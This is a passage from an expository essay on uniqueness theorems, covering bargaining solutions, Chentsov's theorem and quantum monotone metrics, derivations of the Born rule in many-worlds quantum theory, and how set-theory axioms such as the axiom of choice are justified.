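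This agreement is impressive because Rubinstein's rules don't mention symmetry, independence or products. But the result depends on why the players want to settle. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared impatience with the risk that negotiations break down. Both lead to Nash's solution in the limit, but the utilities and the disagreement point have to match the motive. Suppose Tom would get 1 from another job if the talks broke down, but gets nothing while they continue. With the same utilities in both cases, the risk of breakdown leads to (4.25, 3.83), whereas impatience still leads to (5, 3.33).

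Other rules lead to other solutions. In a procedure that Hervé Moulin published in 1984, the players bid for the right to make a proposal. If the other player rejects the winner's proposal, that player makes a final take-it-or-leave-it offer with probability equal to the winning bid, and otherwise both get nothing.

Suppose the winning bid is 50%. If Ida wins, she must offer Tom 2, which is half of his maximum, and can keep 7. If Tom wins, he must offer her 5, which is half of hers. She would rather win, so she bids more. At 70%, winning would leave her with 5.8 and losing would give her 7, so she would rather lose. At 62.5%, both players are indifferent between winning and losing, and the result is (6.25, 2.5), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The players' maximums matter because either of them might get to make the final offer.

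A designer who knows the players' utilities can build a procedure that produces any solution. Serrano describes a trivial example, in which the players get the chosen solution's payoffs if they all agree to them and a bad outcome if they don't. He wants the rules to work without such knowledge, which excludes the egalitarian solution. Doubling Tom's utilities changes that solution but not his preferences, so it can't change how he plays under fixed rules. Serrano is also reluctant to call procedures "foundations" of a solution, because a procedure's results often depend on details of its rules.

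Serrano (2020), in *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program*, reports several models in which changing one condition changes the solution the players reach. In one model with alternating offers, low costs of disagreement lead to Nash's solution and high costs lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In another, the players reach Nash's solution if they can't revise their claims during the negotiation, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if they can revise all of them. At least for someone who wants to predict the outcome of a particular negotiation, the choice between the two solutions is therefore partly an empirical question about how that negotiation works.

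## The Fisher metric is unique for classical probability and not for quantum states

The Kalai–Smorodinsky axioms have exactly one solution for two bargainers and none for three. Enlarging a domain can also increase the number of solutions from one to infinitely many, as it does for measures of distance between nearby probability distributions.

It takes far more tosses to tell apart two coins that land heads with probabilities of 50% and 50.1% than two coins with probabilities of 1% and 1.1%, because the frequency of heads fluctuates more for a nearly fair coin. The difference in probability is twice the standard error after about a million tosses for the first pair and about 40,000 for the second.

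The Fisher information metric, or Fisher metric, reflects this difference. If the probabilities pᵢ change by small amounts dpᵢ, the squared length of the change is

ds² = Σ dpᵢ²/pᵢ.

For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the Fisher metric is dp²/[p(1 − p)]. For the same small change dp, this is about 25 times as large at p = 1% as at p = 50%. The number of tosses needed to distinguish p from p + dp is inversely proportional to it.

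Several other quantities lead to the same formula. The relative entropy between neighbouring distributions, in natural logarithms, is approximately ½ds². The Rényi divergences of other finite orders are also approximately multiples of ds², so the choice among them hardly matters for close distributions, though data processing leaves it open for distant ones. Petz and Sudár (1999) describe two more connections in *Extending the Fisher metric to density matrices*. If we plot 2√pᵢ instead of pᵢ, the distributions lie on a sphere of radius 2, and ds is ordinary length on its surface. The Cramér–Rao inequality uses the same quantity to limit how precisely anyone can estimate a parameter. For n tosses of a coin, no unbiased estimate of p can have a variance below p(1 − p)/n, and the observed frequency of heads has exactly this variance.

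### Chentsov's theorem

A Riemannian metric gives every small change a length whose square is a quadratic function of the change, as in Pythagoras's theorem. The coefficients of that function may vary smoothly from point to point. The Soviet mathematician Nikolai Chentsov asked which Riemannian metrics on finite probability distributions stay the same when outcomes are split in a way that adds no information.

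For example, suppose we roll a fair die after every toss that lands heads and record whether it shows a six. If heads has probability p, it splits into two outcomes with probabilities p/6 and 5p/6. The roll adds no information about the coin, and ignoring it recovers the original data. As Fujiwara (2022) explains in *Hommage to Chentsov's theorem*, Chentsov concluded that the geometry must be the same with and without the die. He proved that, up to a constant factor, only the Fisher metric meets this requirement for all such splits.

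Splitting heads, which has probability p, into two outcomes with probabilities p/6 and 5p/6 leaves the Fisher metric unchanged, because (dp/6)²/(p/6) + (5dp/6)²/(5p/6) = dp²/p. The same split changes the ordinary squared distance Σ dpᵢ², reducing the contribution of heads by 28%.

The uniqueness proof starts with n equally likely outcomes. Exchanging two of them leaves the distribution unchanged, so the squared length must be symmetric in the dpᵢ. Every symmetric quadratic function is a combination of Σ dpᵢ² and (Σ dpᵢ)², and the second is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. The squared length is therefore αₙ Σ dpᵢ² for some constant αₙ.

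Splitting each outcome into k equal parts replaces each dpᵢ with k changes of dpᵢ/k. The length stays the same only if αₖₙ = kαₙ. For example, α₆ equals both 3α₂ and 2α₃, so α₂/2 = α₃/3. By the same reasoning, αₙ/n is the same number c for every n. Since each pᵢ is 1/n, the squared length is c Σ dpᵢ²/pᵢ.

For the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, we can split the first outcome into three equal parts and the second into two, which gives six equally likely outcomes. Their squared length is

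6c [3(dp₁/3)² + 2(dp₂/2)² + dp₃²] = c(2dp₁² + 3dp₂² + 6dp₃²),

which is again c Σ dpᵢ²/pᵢ. This works for all rational probabilities, and continuity extends the result to the others.

Uniqueness requires continuity here for the same reason as in Cauchy's equation. If g is one of Hamel's irregular solutions, adding (Σ g(pᵢ) dpᵢ/pᵢ)² to the Fisher metric gives another formula that stays the same when an outcome is split. The extra term is zero at rational probabilities, because g(pᵢ) is then proportional to pᵢ and the dpᵢ sum to zero.

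The requirement that squared length be quadratic excludes a more serious rival, Σ |dpᵢ|. Splitting outcomes also leaves this sum unchanged, and it determines how well someone can guess which of two coins produced a single toss. By this measure, the two pairs of coins are equally hard to tell apart, with a 50.05% chance of guessing correctly. The Fisher metric is the right choice for large samples, where the standard error matters, but someone with only one observation has no obvious reason to want a Riemannian metric.

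Fujiwara reports that Chentsov's requirement also leaves open which paths count as straight, allowing a whole family of rules. For example, the midpoint between coins with a 50% and a 90% probability of heads is 70% if we average the probabilities, 75% if we average the logarithms of the odds, and about 72% if we follow the shortest path on the sphere. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) presents Chentsov's theorem under the heading of canonicity, which is a fair description for lengths.

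### Larger classical domains

Campbell (1986), in *An extended Čencov characterization of the information metric*, dropped the condition that the numbers add up to 1. They might then be counts of animals of each species in a forest. Montúfar, Rauh and Ay (2014), in *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes*, restate his result. If xᵢ is the number for species i and m is the total, the squared length must be

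A(m) (Σ dxᵢ)² + C(m) m Σ dxᵢ²/xᵢ,

where A and C can be any smooth functions that keep it positive. The first term disappears when the total is fixed, which brings back the Fisher metric. If the total can vary, an ecologist has to decide how much a growing population counts compared with a changing mix of species, and the axiom gives no answer.

Montúfar and colleagues studied tables of conditional probabilities, such as a robot's probabilities for each action in each situation. Three reasonable ways of extending the theorem all give a weighted sum of Fisher metrics, one per situation, but the weights differ. One version weights each situation by how often it arises, so a change in the robot's behaviour counts for more in a common situation. The choice matters in practice because some training methods use the metric to decide the direction of each step. In a simple example, the frequency-weighted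 version had the fastest eventual convergence when the weights were chosen optimally, but Montúfar and colleagues conclude that the right metric depends on the problem.

The difficulties with infinitely many outcomes are mostly technical. Ay, Jost and colleagues (2012), in *Information geometry and sufficient statistics*, showed that the Fisher metric is still the only metric, up to a constant, that satisfies a continuity condition and is invariant under every sufficient statistic, which is a summary of the data that loses no information about the unknown parameter. Their proof approximates each change in the distribution by one that takes finitely many values, which reduces the problem to Chentsov's. Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, gave a less technical proof for families such as the normal distributions. It compares one observation with many independent ones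 and uses the central limit theorem.

Bauer, Bruveris and Michor (2014), in *Uniqueness of the Fisher-Rao metric on the space of smooth densities*, assumed less. They required only that smooth changes of coordinates leave the metric on smooth densities unchanged. This makes the metric unique for densities on any closed space of two or more dimensions, such as the surface of a globe, but not for densities on a circle, such as the distribution of wind directions.

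The circle allows extra metrics because a density on it defines a distance between two points, which is the probability between them. Using this distance, one can measure how quickly the relative change in density varies around the circle and add the square of that rate to the metric without choosing coordinates. On a globe, a density gives the probability of each region but no distance between two points. Ay and colleagues' stronger requirement excludes the extra metrics on the circle, because cutting the circle into arcs and rearranging them loses no information but would change the rates at the cuts.

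### Replacing distributions with density matrices

Describing a quantum system takes more than one probability distribution. An experimenter can measure an electron's spin along any direction, and the result is always up or down. The electron's density matrix is a two-by-two table of complex numbers from which one can calculate the probability of each result for every direction. A two-level system like this one is called a qubit.

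We can picture the state of a qubit as an arrow whose length r, the Bloch radius, is at most 1. The probability of measuring "up" along a direction is (1 + x)/2, where x is the arrow's component in that direction. If an arrow of length 0.6 points straight up, the probability is 80% for a vertical measurement and 50% for a horizontal one.

The density matrix of this state has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Lengthening the arrow changes only the diagonal, whereas tilting it makes the other two entries nonzero. Two matrices commute if multiplying them in either order gives the same result. The original and tilted states don't commute, but states whose arrows lie along the same line do, and we can treat them as ordinary distributions over "up" and "down".

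The natural quantum counterpart of Chentsov's requirement is that no physical processing of a system, such as measuring it or letting it interact with another system, may increase the length of a change in its state. For ordinary distributions, this implies his requirement. Merging the parts of a split outcome undoes the split, so if neither step can increase the length, both must preserve it. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) restates the known result that the two versions of the theorem are equivalent on finite sets of outcomes.

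Elena Morozova and Chentsov studied the quantum case in 1989. They showed that at a diagonal density matrix with entries pⱼ, the squared length of a small change A must have the form

ds² = Σ |Aⱼₖ|²/m(pⱼ, pₖ),

where the sum runs over all entries of A, and m(p, p) = p if we choose the scale to match the Fisher metric. They had several candidates for m but, as Hansen recounts in *Characterization of symmetric monotone metrics on the state space of quantum systems*, it was not clear that any of them worked.

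Dénes Petz completed the classification in 1996. The allowed functions are exactly m(x, y) = y f(x/y), where f is operator monotone, f(t) = t f(1/t) and f(1) = 1. A function f is operator monotone if, for matrices H and K of any size, f(H) − f(K) has no negative eigenvalues whenever H − K has none. Here f(H) is the matrix obtained by applying f to the eigenvalues of H. The square root is operator monotone but the square is not, although both functions increase on the positive numbers.

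Each allowed m is a kind of average of its two arguments, so choosing a metric means choosing an average of 0.8 and 0.2. Lengthening the arrow by dr changes each diagonal entry by dr/2, and the squared length of this change is 1.5625 dr² under every metric. Tilting the arrow by a small angle θ, in radians, puts 0.3θ in both off-diagonal positions, and the squared length of that change is 0.18θ²/m.

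| Metric | Average of 0.8 and 0.2 | Coefficient along the radius (of dr²) | Coefficient across it (of θ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | arithmetic, 0.5 | 1.5625 | 0.36 |
| Wigner–Yanase | square of the mean square root, 0.45 | 1.5625 | 0.40 |
| Kubo–Mori | difference divided by difference of logarithms, 0.433 | 1.5625 | 0.416 |
| Geometric | geometric, 0.4 | 1.5625 | 0.45 |
| Largest | harmonic, 0.32 | 1.5625 | 0.5625 |

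Petz and Sudár prove that the arithmetic average gives the smallest metric and the harmonic average the largest. This rules out a quadratic mean, which would be 0.583 here.

Uniqueness fails for quantum states because the splitting step of Chentsov's proof doesn't work for every change to the state. With classical probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, we can split the first outcome into four equal parts to get five equally likely outcomes. In the quantum case, splitting "up" but not "down" requires a process that treats the two results differently, and such a process can't preserve the off-diagonal entries, which connect "up" with "down". Adding an independent quantum system preserves these entries but splits 0.8 and 0.2 in the same proportions, so their ratio remains four to one. We therefore can't reduce this case to the case of equal probabilities, where symmetry fixes the answer, and a function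 of the ratio, f, remains free.

*Monotone Riemannian Metrics and Relative Entropy on Non-Commutative Probability Spaces* explains the difference in terms of multiplication. Dividing dp² by p has only one meaning for numbers, but for matrices, left and right division can give different results, and the two can be combined in many ways.

### Further requirements

A requirement about estimation picks out one metric in the simplest case. Suppose an experimenter wants to find the tilt θ of the arrow. Measuring horizontally, in the direction of the tilt, gives "up" with probability 0.5 + 0.3θ. The Fisher metric for this ordinary distribution is (0.3θ)²/0.25 = 0.36θ², which equals the smallest quantum metric. A measurement is a kind of processing, so no allowed metric can be below this value. Samuel Braunstein and Carlton Caves proved in 1994 that the best measurement reaches the smallest metric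 in general. The smallest metric is therefore the right one for determining how well an experiment can distinguish two neighbouring quantum states.

This answer is less clear when several quantities are unknown. If the arrow may tilt both north and east, the best measurements for the two angles are along different horizontal directions, and they disturb each other when made on the same electron. An experiment then usually can't reach all the limits given by the smallest metric at once. Petz and Sudár note that the largest metric also arose from a generalization of the Cramér–Rao inequality, and *Bayesian Monotone Metrics for Multiparameter Quantum Estimation* (2026) still uses Petz's whole family.

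Other requirements lead to other metrics. Petz and Sudár show that if the metric has to be the second derivative of a function of the density matrix D of the form Tr G(D), it must be the Kubo–Mori metric, which comes from the quantum version of Shannon entropy. This metric is also preferred in quantum statistical mechanics. *The Uniqueness of the Chentsov Metric* (Grasselli and Streater, 2001) derives it from two rules for straight paths, one that averages probabilities and one that averages their logarithms. For ordinary distributions, these rules are dual under the Fisher metric, meaning that carrying one small change along a path by the first rule and another by the second preserves their inner product. For density matrices, only multiples of the Kubo–Mori metric have this property. Replacing 2√pᵢ in the sphere construction with twice the square root of the density matrix gives the Wigner–Yanase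 metric.

For classical probabilities, estimation, entropy and the geometry of the sphere all lead to the Fisher metric, which is good evidence that it is canonical there. For quantum states, the same three approaches lead to different metrics, with coefficients of 0.36, 0.416 and 0.40. Each may be canonical for its own purpose, but the principle that processing cannot make states easier to distinguish does not determine which one to use.

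## Derivations of the Born rule and the charge of circularity

Quantum metrics assume a rule, which Max Born proposed in 1926, for turning a quantum state into probabilities. A particle's state can be a combination, or superposition, of states that correspond to different measurement results. Each of these states has an amplitude, a number that may be negative or complex. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. If the amplitudes of "up" and "down" are √(2/3) and √(1/3), the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Adlam and Barandes (2026) note in *Against Many Worlds* that experiments have confirmed some of the rule's predictions to 13 decimal places.

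Textbooks treat the Born rule as a separate postulate about measurement. Between measurements, a quantum state changes deterministically, according to Schrödinger's equation. In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, this equation always applies to everything, including observers. After someone measures a spin, the state contains a branch in which they see "up" and another in which they see "down", and both are real. If both results are certain to occur, it is unclear what it means to give one of them a probability of 2/3. A derivation of the Born rule has to explain what this probability means as well as why it equals the squared amplitude.

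### Gleason's theorem

In 1957 Andrew Gleason proved a uniqueness theorem for the Born rule. Quantum theory represents each possible result of a measurement by a direction in an abstract space, and a complete measurement by a full set of perpendicular axes. Gleason assumed that every direction has a probability between 0 and 1, and that the probabilities along any full set of axes add up to 1. He proved that if the space has at least three dimensions, the Born rule gives all these probabilities from a single density matrix. Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999) note in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* that the theorem does not assume continuity. It is enough that the probabilities are bounded, much as Darboux's condition is enough to make solutions of Cauchy's equation linear.

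The decisive and easily overlooked assumption is that a direction must have the same probability whichever other axes complete the measurement. Physicists call this noncontextuality. Dividing the probability equally among all results with nonzero amplitudes would violate it. If a state has an amplitude of 1/√3 along each of three axes, each result gets 1/3. If the first axis stays fixed and the other two are rotated until one of them is perpendicular to the state, only two results still have nonzero amplitudes, so the first gets 1/2, whereas the Born rule gives it 1/3 in both cases.

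In two dimensions, choosing one axis determines the other, so noncontextuality excludes nothing. If an electron's arrow has component x along the measured direction, the Born rule gives "up" a probability of (1 + x)/2. A probability of (1 + x³)/2 would also satisfy Gleason's assumptions, because the probabilities of opposite results would still add to 1. For a similar reason, locality failed to single out the log score when there were only two outcomes.

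An experimenter can check noncontextuality without knowing the Born rule, by comparing how often a result occurs alongside different alternatives. This makes Gleason's theorem good evidence for the rule, provided that results have probabilities. Barnum and colleagues find it hard to imagine a cleaner derivation. Saunders, in *Derivation of the Born Rule from Operational Assumptions*, considers the theorem's premises too strong to have direct operational meaning and starts from assumptions about experiments instead. For the many-worlds interpretation, though, the theorem assumes too much, because whether results have probabilities at all is disputed.

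### Betting in a branching world

In *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, Deutsch (1999) asked how a rational person who knows quantum theory but not the Born rule would bet on measurement outcomes. He argued that if such a person must bet as if squared amplitudes were probabilities, then that is what the rule means in practice.

Suppose a game pays 10 units of utility for "up" and nothing for "down", and the two outcomes have equal amplitudes. Let V be the value of playing it. Deutsch assumed that taking the bank's side, which loses 10 for "up", is worth −V. If the banker also receives 10 whatever happens, the banker gets nothing for "up" and 10 for "down", so this swapped game is worth 10 − V. If it is worth as much as the original game, then V = 10 − V, so V must be 5.

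Barnum and colleagues objected that an ambiguity in Deutsch's notation hid the last step. If "up" always occurred, the original game would be worth 10 and the swapped one 0, which is consistent with everything before that step. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) also finds that Deutsch introduced an unstated probabilistic assumption, and that this assumption supplies the continuity needed to cover all real probabilities.

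Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, replaced the hidden step with explicit axioms. Some of them concern which acts are available. For example, a person can always erase the record of a result while keeping the reward. The others concern rational preferences:

- Ordering: preferences between acts are complete and transitive.
- Diachronic consistency: if a person's future self in every branch would prefer one continuation to another, so does the person now.
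- Microstate indifference: the person ignores microscopic details that do not change the macroscopic state.
- Branching indifference: the person does not care whether a branch splits, as long as the reward stays the same.
- State supervenience: preferences depend only on the physical states that the acts produce.
- Solution continuity: sufficiently small changes to two acts do not reverse a preference between them.

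Suppose the outcomes "up" and "down" have equal amplitudes, and one act gives a reward for "up" while another gives the same reward for "down". After the reward is given, the person can erase the record of the spin. By branching indifference, their future selves do not mind the erasure, so by diachronic consistency the person does not mind it now. After erasure, both acts produce the same state, which has one branch with the reward and one without it. By state supervenience, the two acts are equally good.

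For unequal amplitudes, suppose the rewarded branch has a squared amplitude of 2/3 and the other has 1/3. The person's future self in the rewarded branch can split it into two equal branches by measuring another particle. Quantum evolution preserves the sum of the squared amplitudes, so each new branch has 1/3. Since the person does not mind the split, the original act is as good as one that gives the reward in two of three equal branches. Wallace then constructs utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, with squared amplitudes in place of probabilities.

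The obvious rival to the Born rule is branch counting, which gives every branch the same weight. Under this rule, a reward in one of two branches counts for half its value. If the rewarded branch then splits in two, the reward counts for two thirds, although nobody receives anything more. Branching indifference and diachronic consistency together exclude such a change, as well as weights based on any power of the amplitude other than the square.

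| Weight of a branch | Share before the split | Share after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all branches | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Size of the amplitude | 0.59 | 2/3 |
| Squared amplitude | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Fourth power of the amplitude | 0.80 | 2/3 |

More generally, let f(p) be the weight of a branch with squared amplitude p. Branching indifference requires f(p + q) = f(p) + f(q), which is Cauchy's equation. Since weights cannot be negative, the only solutions are f(p) = cp. The square comes from quantum evolution and the additivity from branching indifference, so branching indifference is the first axiom to examine for anyone who doubts the derivation.

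Wallace also discusses less obvious rivals. David Albert jokingly proposed multiplying the squared amplitude by the agent's body mass, since there is "more of him" in some branches. An agent following this rule would want their future selves to gain weight after good results and lose it after bad ones, even if those selves did not want to. This violates diachronic consistency. Huw Price suggested that benefits in some branches might never justify severe suffering in another, however small its amplitude. Wallace replies that a very low utility for suffering captures most of this concern, and that the absolute version violates continuity. He grants that one could drop continuity and extend the Born rule to infinite utilities.

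### Zurek's argument from entanglement

Wojciech Zurek's derivation, first published in 2003, uses a symmetry of entangled particles instead of preferences. Suppose the state of two particles combines "up, left" and "down, right" with equal amplitudes. "Up" and "left" always occur together, so they have the same probability.

Exchanging "up" and "down" on the first particle, without touching the second, gives a state that combines "down, left" and "up, right". "Down" now has the same probability as "left", whose probability has not changed. Exchanging "left" and "right" on the second particle then restores the original state without touching the first particle, so the probability of "down" stays the same. "Up" and "down" must therefore have been equally probable in the original state. Unequal amplitudes again reduce to equal ones if one splits the larger term and adds the probabilities of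 its parts.

Zurek's argument assumes that acting on one particle does not change the probabilities for the other. There is an independent reason to accept this, because otherwise people could use distant particles to send instantaneous signals. But Zurek, like Gleason, also assumes that measurement results have probabilities.

Steeger and Read, in *Everettian chance in no uncertain terms*, describe a related proposal by Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll, which tries to explain these probabilities through the uncertainty of observers who have not yet looked at a measurement result and so may not know which branch they are in. Adlam and Barandes reply that symmetries justify probabilities only if they are symmetries of a process that selects one outcome. A dartboard's roundness, for example, gives no reason to expect evenly distributed darts if the thrower favours one side. The many-worlds interpretation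 has no process that selects one outcome.

This seems right about objective chances but too strong about beliefs. People can wake up unsure whether it is Monday or Tuesday, even though no random process selected the day. But their uncertainty alone does not determine how they should divide their confidence between the two days.

### Does decoherence presuppose the rule?

All these arguments require some way to distinguish one branch from another. Physicists appeal to decoherence, in which a system's surroundings record its state so thoroughly that the branches practically stop interfering. For example, if each air molecule that bounces off an object ends up in one of two states, depending on where the object is, those states might have an overlap of 0.9, where 1 means identical and 0 means perfectly distinguishable. After 100 molecules, the two possible states of the surroundings have an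 overlap of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, the square of which is less than a billionth. The overlap keeps shrinking as more molecules bounce off, but it never reaches zero.

In *Measurement Outcomes and Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Baker (2006) asks what justifies ignoring the remainder. The usual answer is that events with tiny squared amplitudes are improbable, but this relies on the Born rule or something close to it. Deutsch and Wallace define bets by the payoff in each branch, so their proof would need the Born rule to identify the branches before it could derive the rule. Dawid and Thébault (2015), in *Many worlds*, list Zurek and Adrian Kent among others who have made this kind of objection.

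Baker discusses a reply that Wayne Myrvold suggested to him. A branch with zero amplitude does not exist, so it is safe to give it zero probability. A testable theory must also make similar predictions for states too similar to distinguish, so a tiny amplitude should mean a tiny probability. Baker answers that this assumes the many-worlds interpretation makes satisfactory predictions, which is what its defenders have to show. He adds that an event with a tiny amplitude does not "approximately" fail to happen, since it does happen in some branch.

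According to Dawid and Thébault, Wallace replies that branches are robust patterns in the quantum state. Small interference terms show that the branches evolve almost independently, whether or not anyone interprets their size as a probability. Dawid and Thébault object that robustness matters to physics only if it has observable consequences, and that these depend on probabilities.

Franklin's *Incoherent?* (2023) offers a counterexample to this last claim. Hyperion, a potato-shaped moon of Saturn, moves chaotically, and decoherence theory predicts that it has a definite classical orbit. This prediction is not probabilistic, so one can judge, without treating squared amplitudes as probabilities, whether neglecting the interference terms works. Franklin acknowledges that the calculation still uses squared amplitudes, but interprets them there as weights for an average. Steeger and Read also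 try to define branches without probability, as isolated parts of the state.

Adlam and Barandes are not satisfied with such replies. When Newtonian physicists treat a slightly flattened planet as a sphere, they can use their theory to calculate how much this changes what they should observe. Adlam and Barandes argue that no such calculation is possible in the many-worlds interpretation until one knows what amplitudes mean for observation. They also point to branches in which a bookmaker who has set up a sure win spontaneously fails to collect. The bettor's loss is certain only if one ignores these branches, and one cannot dismiss them as improbable before the Born rule has been derived.

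Franklin's reply seems strong enough to defend the existence of branches, because near-independence is a fact about how the parts of the state evolve. Ignoring small branches in which people live and bets go wrong is harder to justify, because it requires a reason to care less about them, and the derivation is supposed to provide that reason.

### Do the axioms encode the rule?

Barnum and colleagues raised a different objection. They argued that complete and transitive preferences, together with standard axioms of decision theory, already guarantee that a person has probabilities. Treating equal amplitudes alike is then just the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives that one has no reason to distinguish. That principle would apply only if amplitudes were already relevant to probability.

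Wallace answers the first point by arguing that ordinary decision theory guarantees that a person has some probabilities but does not determine their values. It allows a person to be 99% confident that an apparently fair coin will land heads. Philosophers usually add a postulate that beliefs should match known chances, whereas Wallace claims to prove the corresponding link for squared amplitudes. He therefore thinks it unfair to demand more from the many-worlds interpretation than from other theories of chance.

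Wallace's 2009 proof improves on an earlier version by deriving "Equivalence", an assumption that explicitly mentioned squared amplitudes, as a later addition to *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) notes. The same addition comments that Wallace has shown only that his assumptions imply the Born rule, so the question is whether to grant them. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) found some problems in the formal proof and suggested corrections. In the second part of the analysis, Mandolesi (2018) also criticized the concepts and axioms, and denied that the theorem makes it rational to decide by the Born rule.

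Adlam and Barandes ask why anyone should be rational in Wallace's sense. The usual answer is that rational people are more likely to succeed, but this answer uses probability. In some branches, people who break every rule of good sense prosper all their lives. Wallace defends diachronic consistency differently, arguing that because branching happens all the time, nobody could carry out a plan if their present and future selves constantly disagreed about what to do. This argument does not depend on the probability of success, so the objection does not defeat it.

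Branching indifference is harder to defend. Critics can say it simply assumes that the number of branches is irrelevant. Wallace replies that there is no such number, because the count depends on how finely one distinguishes branches, and splitting occurs continuously, far beyond anyone's control. Nobody could therefore follow a strategy of counting branches, even approximately. Adlam and Barandes agree that the count is undefined.

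This argument is convincing against branch counting but less so for the Born rule, because one could conclude that rationality doesn't require any particular way of weighing the branches. Wallace answers that the Born rule is available and satisfies all his axioms, so there is a rational strategy. But this shows at most that following the Born rule is permissible. To show that it is compulsory, he needs branching indifference to be a requirement of rationality, and people's inability to keep track of branches doesn't quite establish that.

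### Deriving measurement from the rest of quantum theory

Masanes, Galley and Müller (2018), in *The measurement postulates of quantum mechanics are operationally redundant*, make a broader claim that does not depend on many worlds. They derive the mathematical structure of measurements, the Born rule and the change of state after a measurement from the other postulates of quantum theory. Their one further assumption is that finitely many numbers characterize any ensemble, or random mixture of states, of a system with a finite-dimensional space. Unlike Gleason, they do not assume that measurements correspond to axes.

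For a mixture of electron spins, the Born rule requires three numbers, the components of the average arrow. The alternative formula (1 + x³)/2 would require ten, the averages of all products of three components. Since ten is also finite, the further assumption does not exclude this formula by itself. Excluding it also requires other postulates, such as those about how systems combine.

Kent disputed in 2023 that the measurement postulates are redundant. The reply, *Response to "The measurement postulates of quantum mechanics are not redundant"* (2023), concedes that the finiteness assumption does not follow from the general framework for describing experiments. It leaves open whether dropping this assumption would allow another rule. *Contradictions or Curiosities?* (2024) continued the debate. "Redundant" seems too strong for postulates that follow only with the help of a new one, though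 the new one is interesting because it does not mention squared amplitudes.

*The Born rule* (2025) argues that every derivation must fail unless it defines measurement in terms of the quantum formalism. Authors often introduce measurement by assuming some apparently obvious consequence of the Born rule, which makes the derivation circular, and the paper finds this problem even in derivations that maximize entropy. Wallace treats measurement as a physical process, but the objection then becomes Baker's question about how to identify branches.

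One can also stop trying to derive the rule. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) discusses the Born–Vaidman rule without claiming to deduce it from constraints on rational belief. Under this rule, one's degree of belief in a result should be proportional to the total "measure of existence" of the worlds where it occurs. Adlam and Barandes object that such principles give a sceptic who rejects them no reason to reconsider.

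### Circular premises and strong premises

The axioms of any uniqueness theorem jointly entail the formula, so a test for circularity has to examine each axiom separately. An axiom is circular if every reason to accept it depends on the formula. If someone who doubts the formula could have an independent reason to accept the axiom, the axiom may still be too strong, but the proof can change that person's mind.

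A premise can be circular with one justification and not with another. Neglecting small interference terms is circular if the reason is that they are improbable, but not if the reason is that the branches evolve almost independently. One reason for branching indifference is that the number of branches is undefined, which might make someone who counts branches reconsider. This reason does not mention squared amplitudes, so the axiom is not circular, even if it is false. In Deutsch's proof, the natural reason to give the original and swapped games the same value was that equal amplitudes mean equal probabilities. Wallace's argument from erasing the records gives a different reason for the same step.

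## Justifying axioms by their content or by their consequences

Whether an axiom can support a formula depends on why people accept the axiom. Philosophers of mathematics distinguish intrinsic justification, which comes from the content of a concept, from extrinsic justification, which comes from an axiom's consequences. They developed this distinction for set theory, the theory of collections in which one can state nearly all of mathematics. Its standard axioms, ZFC, neither prove nor refute some statements, such as the continuum hypothesis, which says that every infinite set of real numbers is as numerous as either the whole numbers or all the real numbers. Settling such a question requires a new axiom, which mathematicians cannot justify by proving it from the old ones.

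Kurt Gödel allowed for both kinds of justification in a 1947 article, which he revised in 1964. Barton, Ternullo and Venturi recount in *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory* (2020) that he thought a deeper understanding of the concept of set might reveal further axioms that belong to it, but that one could also judge an axiom lacking such support "inductively by studying its 'success'". Success included making it much easier to prove results that are also provable without the axiom.

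In *The Regressive Method of Discovering the Premises of Mathematics*, Russell (1907) compared the search for axioms to the search for laws of nature. He argued that we tend to believe the premises of mathematics because we can see that their consequences are true. Hardly anyone's belief that 2 + 2 = 4 rests on a derivation from axioms about sets, but mathematicians would reject axioms that implied 2 + 2 = 5.

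In *Believing the Axioms. I*, Maddy (1988) collected the reasons mathematicians had given for each axiom of ZFC. Even the axiom that sets with the same members are identical, which is close to a definition, has been defended as simpler and more convenient than the alternatives. Mathematicians have defended the axiom that there is an infinite set on the grounds that the real numbers can't be constructed without it. The axiom of replacement says that replacing each member of a set with some object gives another set. George Boolos adopted it because it had many desirable consequences and apparently no undesirable ones. Maddy concluded that the axioms of ZFC have no special status compared with new candidates.

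### The axiom of choice

Under the axiom of choice, for any collection of nonempty sets that do not overlap, there is a set with exactly one member from each. For infinitely many pairs of shoes, the set of left shoes works. For infinitely many pairs of identical socks, no rule picks one sock from each pair, but the axiom implies that a suitable set still exists.

Ernst Zermelo used the axiom of choice in 1904 to prove that the members of any set can be ordered so that every nonempty subset has a first member. The proof caused an uproar, and in 1908 he answered his critics by defending the axiom on the basis of both its content and its consequences. Mathematicians had long used the principle without stating it, and he thought only its self-evidence could explain this. Maddy adds that three of its severest critics, René Baire, Émile Borel and Henri Lebesgue, had used it without noticing. Zermelo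 also listed seven theorems that he believed nobody could prove without it.

Later experience strengthened the argument from consequences. Bartel van der Waerden's influential textbook *Modern Algebra* (1930) relied on the axiom. Dutch colleagues persuaded him to drop it from the second edition, but other algebraists protested so strongly at losing so much of the subject that he restored the axiom in the third.

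Some consequences of the axiom of choice are unwelcome. The proofs that Cauchy's equation has irregular solutions, and that some sets of real numbers cannot be assigned a length, both rely on it. Someone who judged the axiom only by whether its consequences look right might well have rejected it. The axiom's content makes these consequences less surprising, because if a set can exist without a rule that defines it, some sets may behave unlike any we can describe.

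### Large cardinals and infinite games

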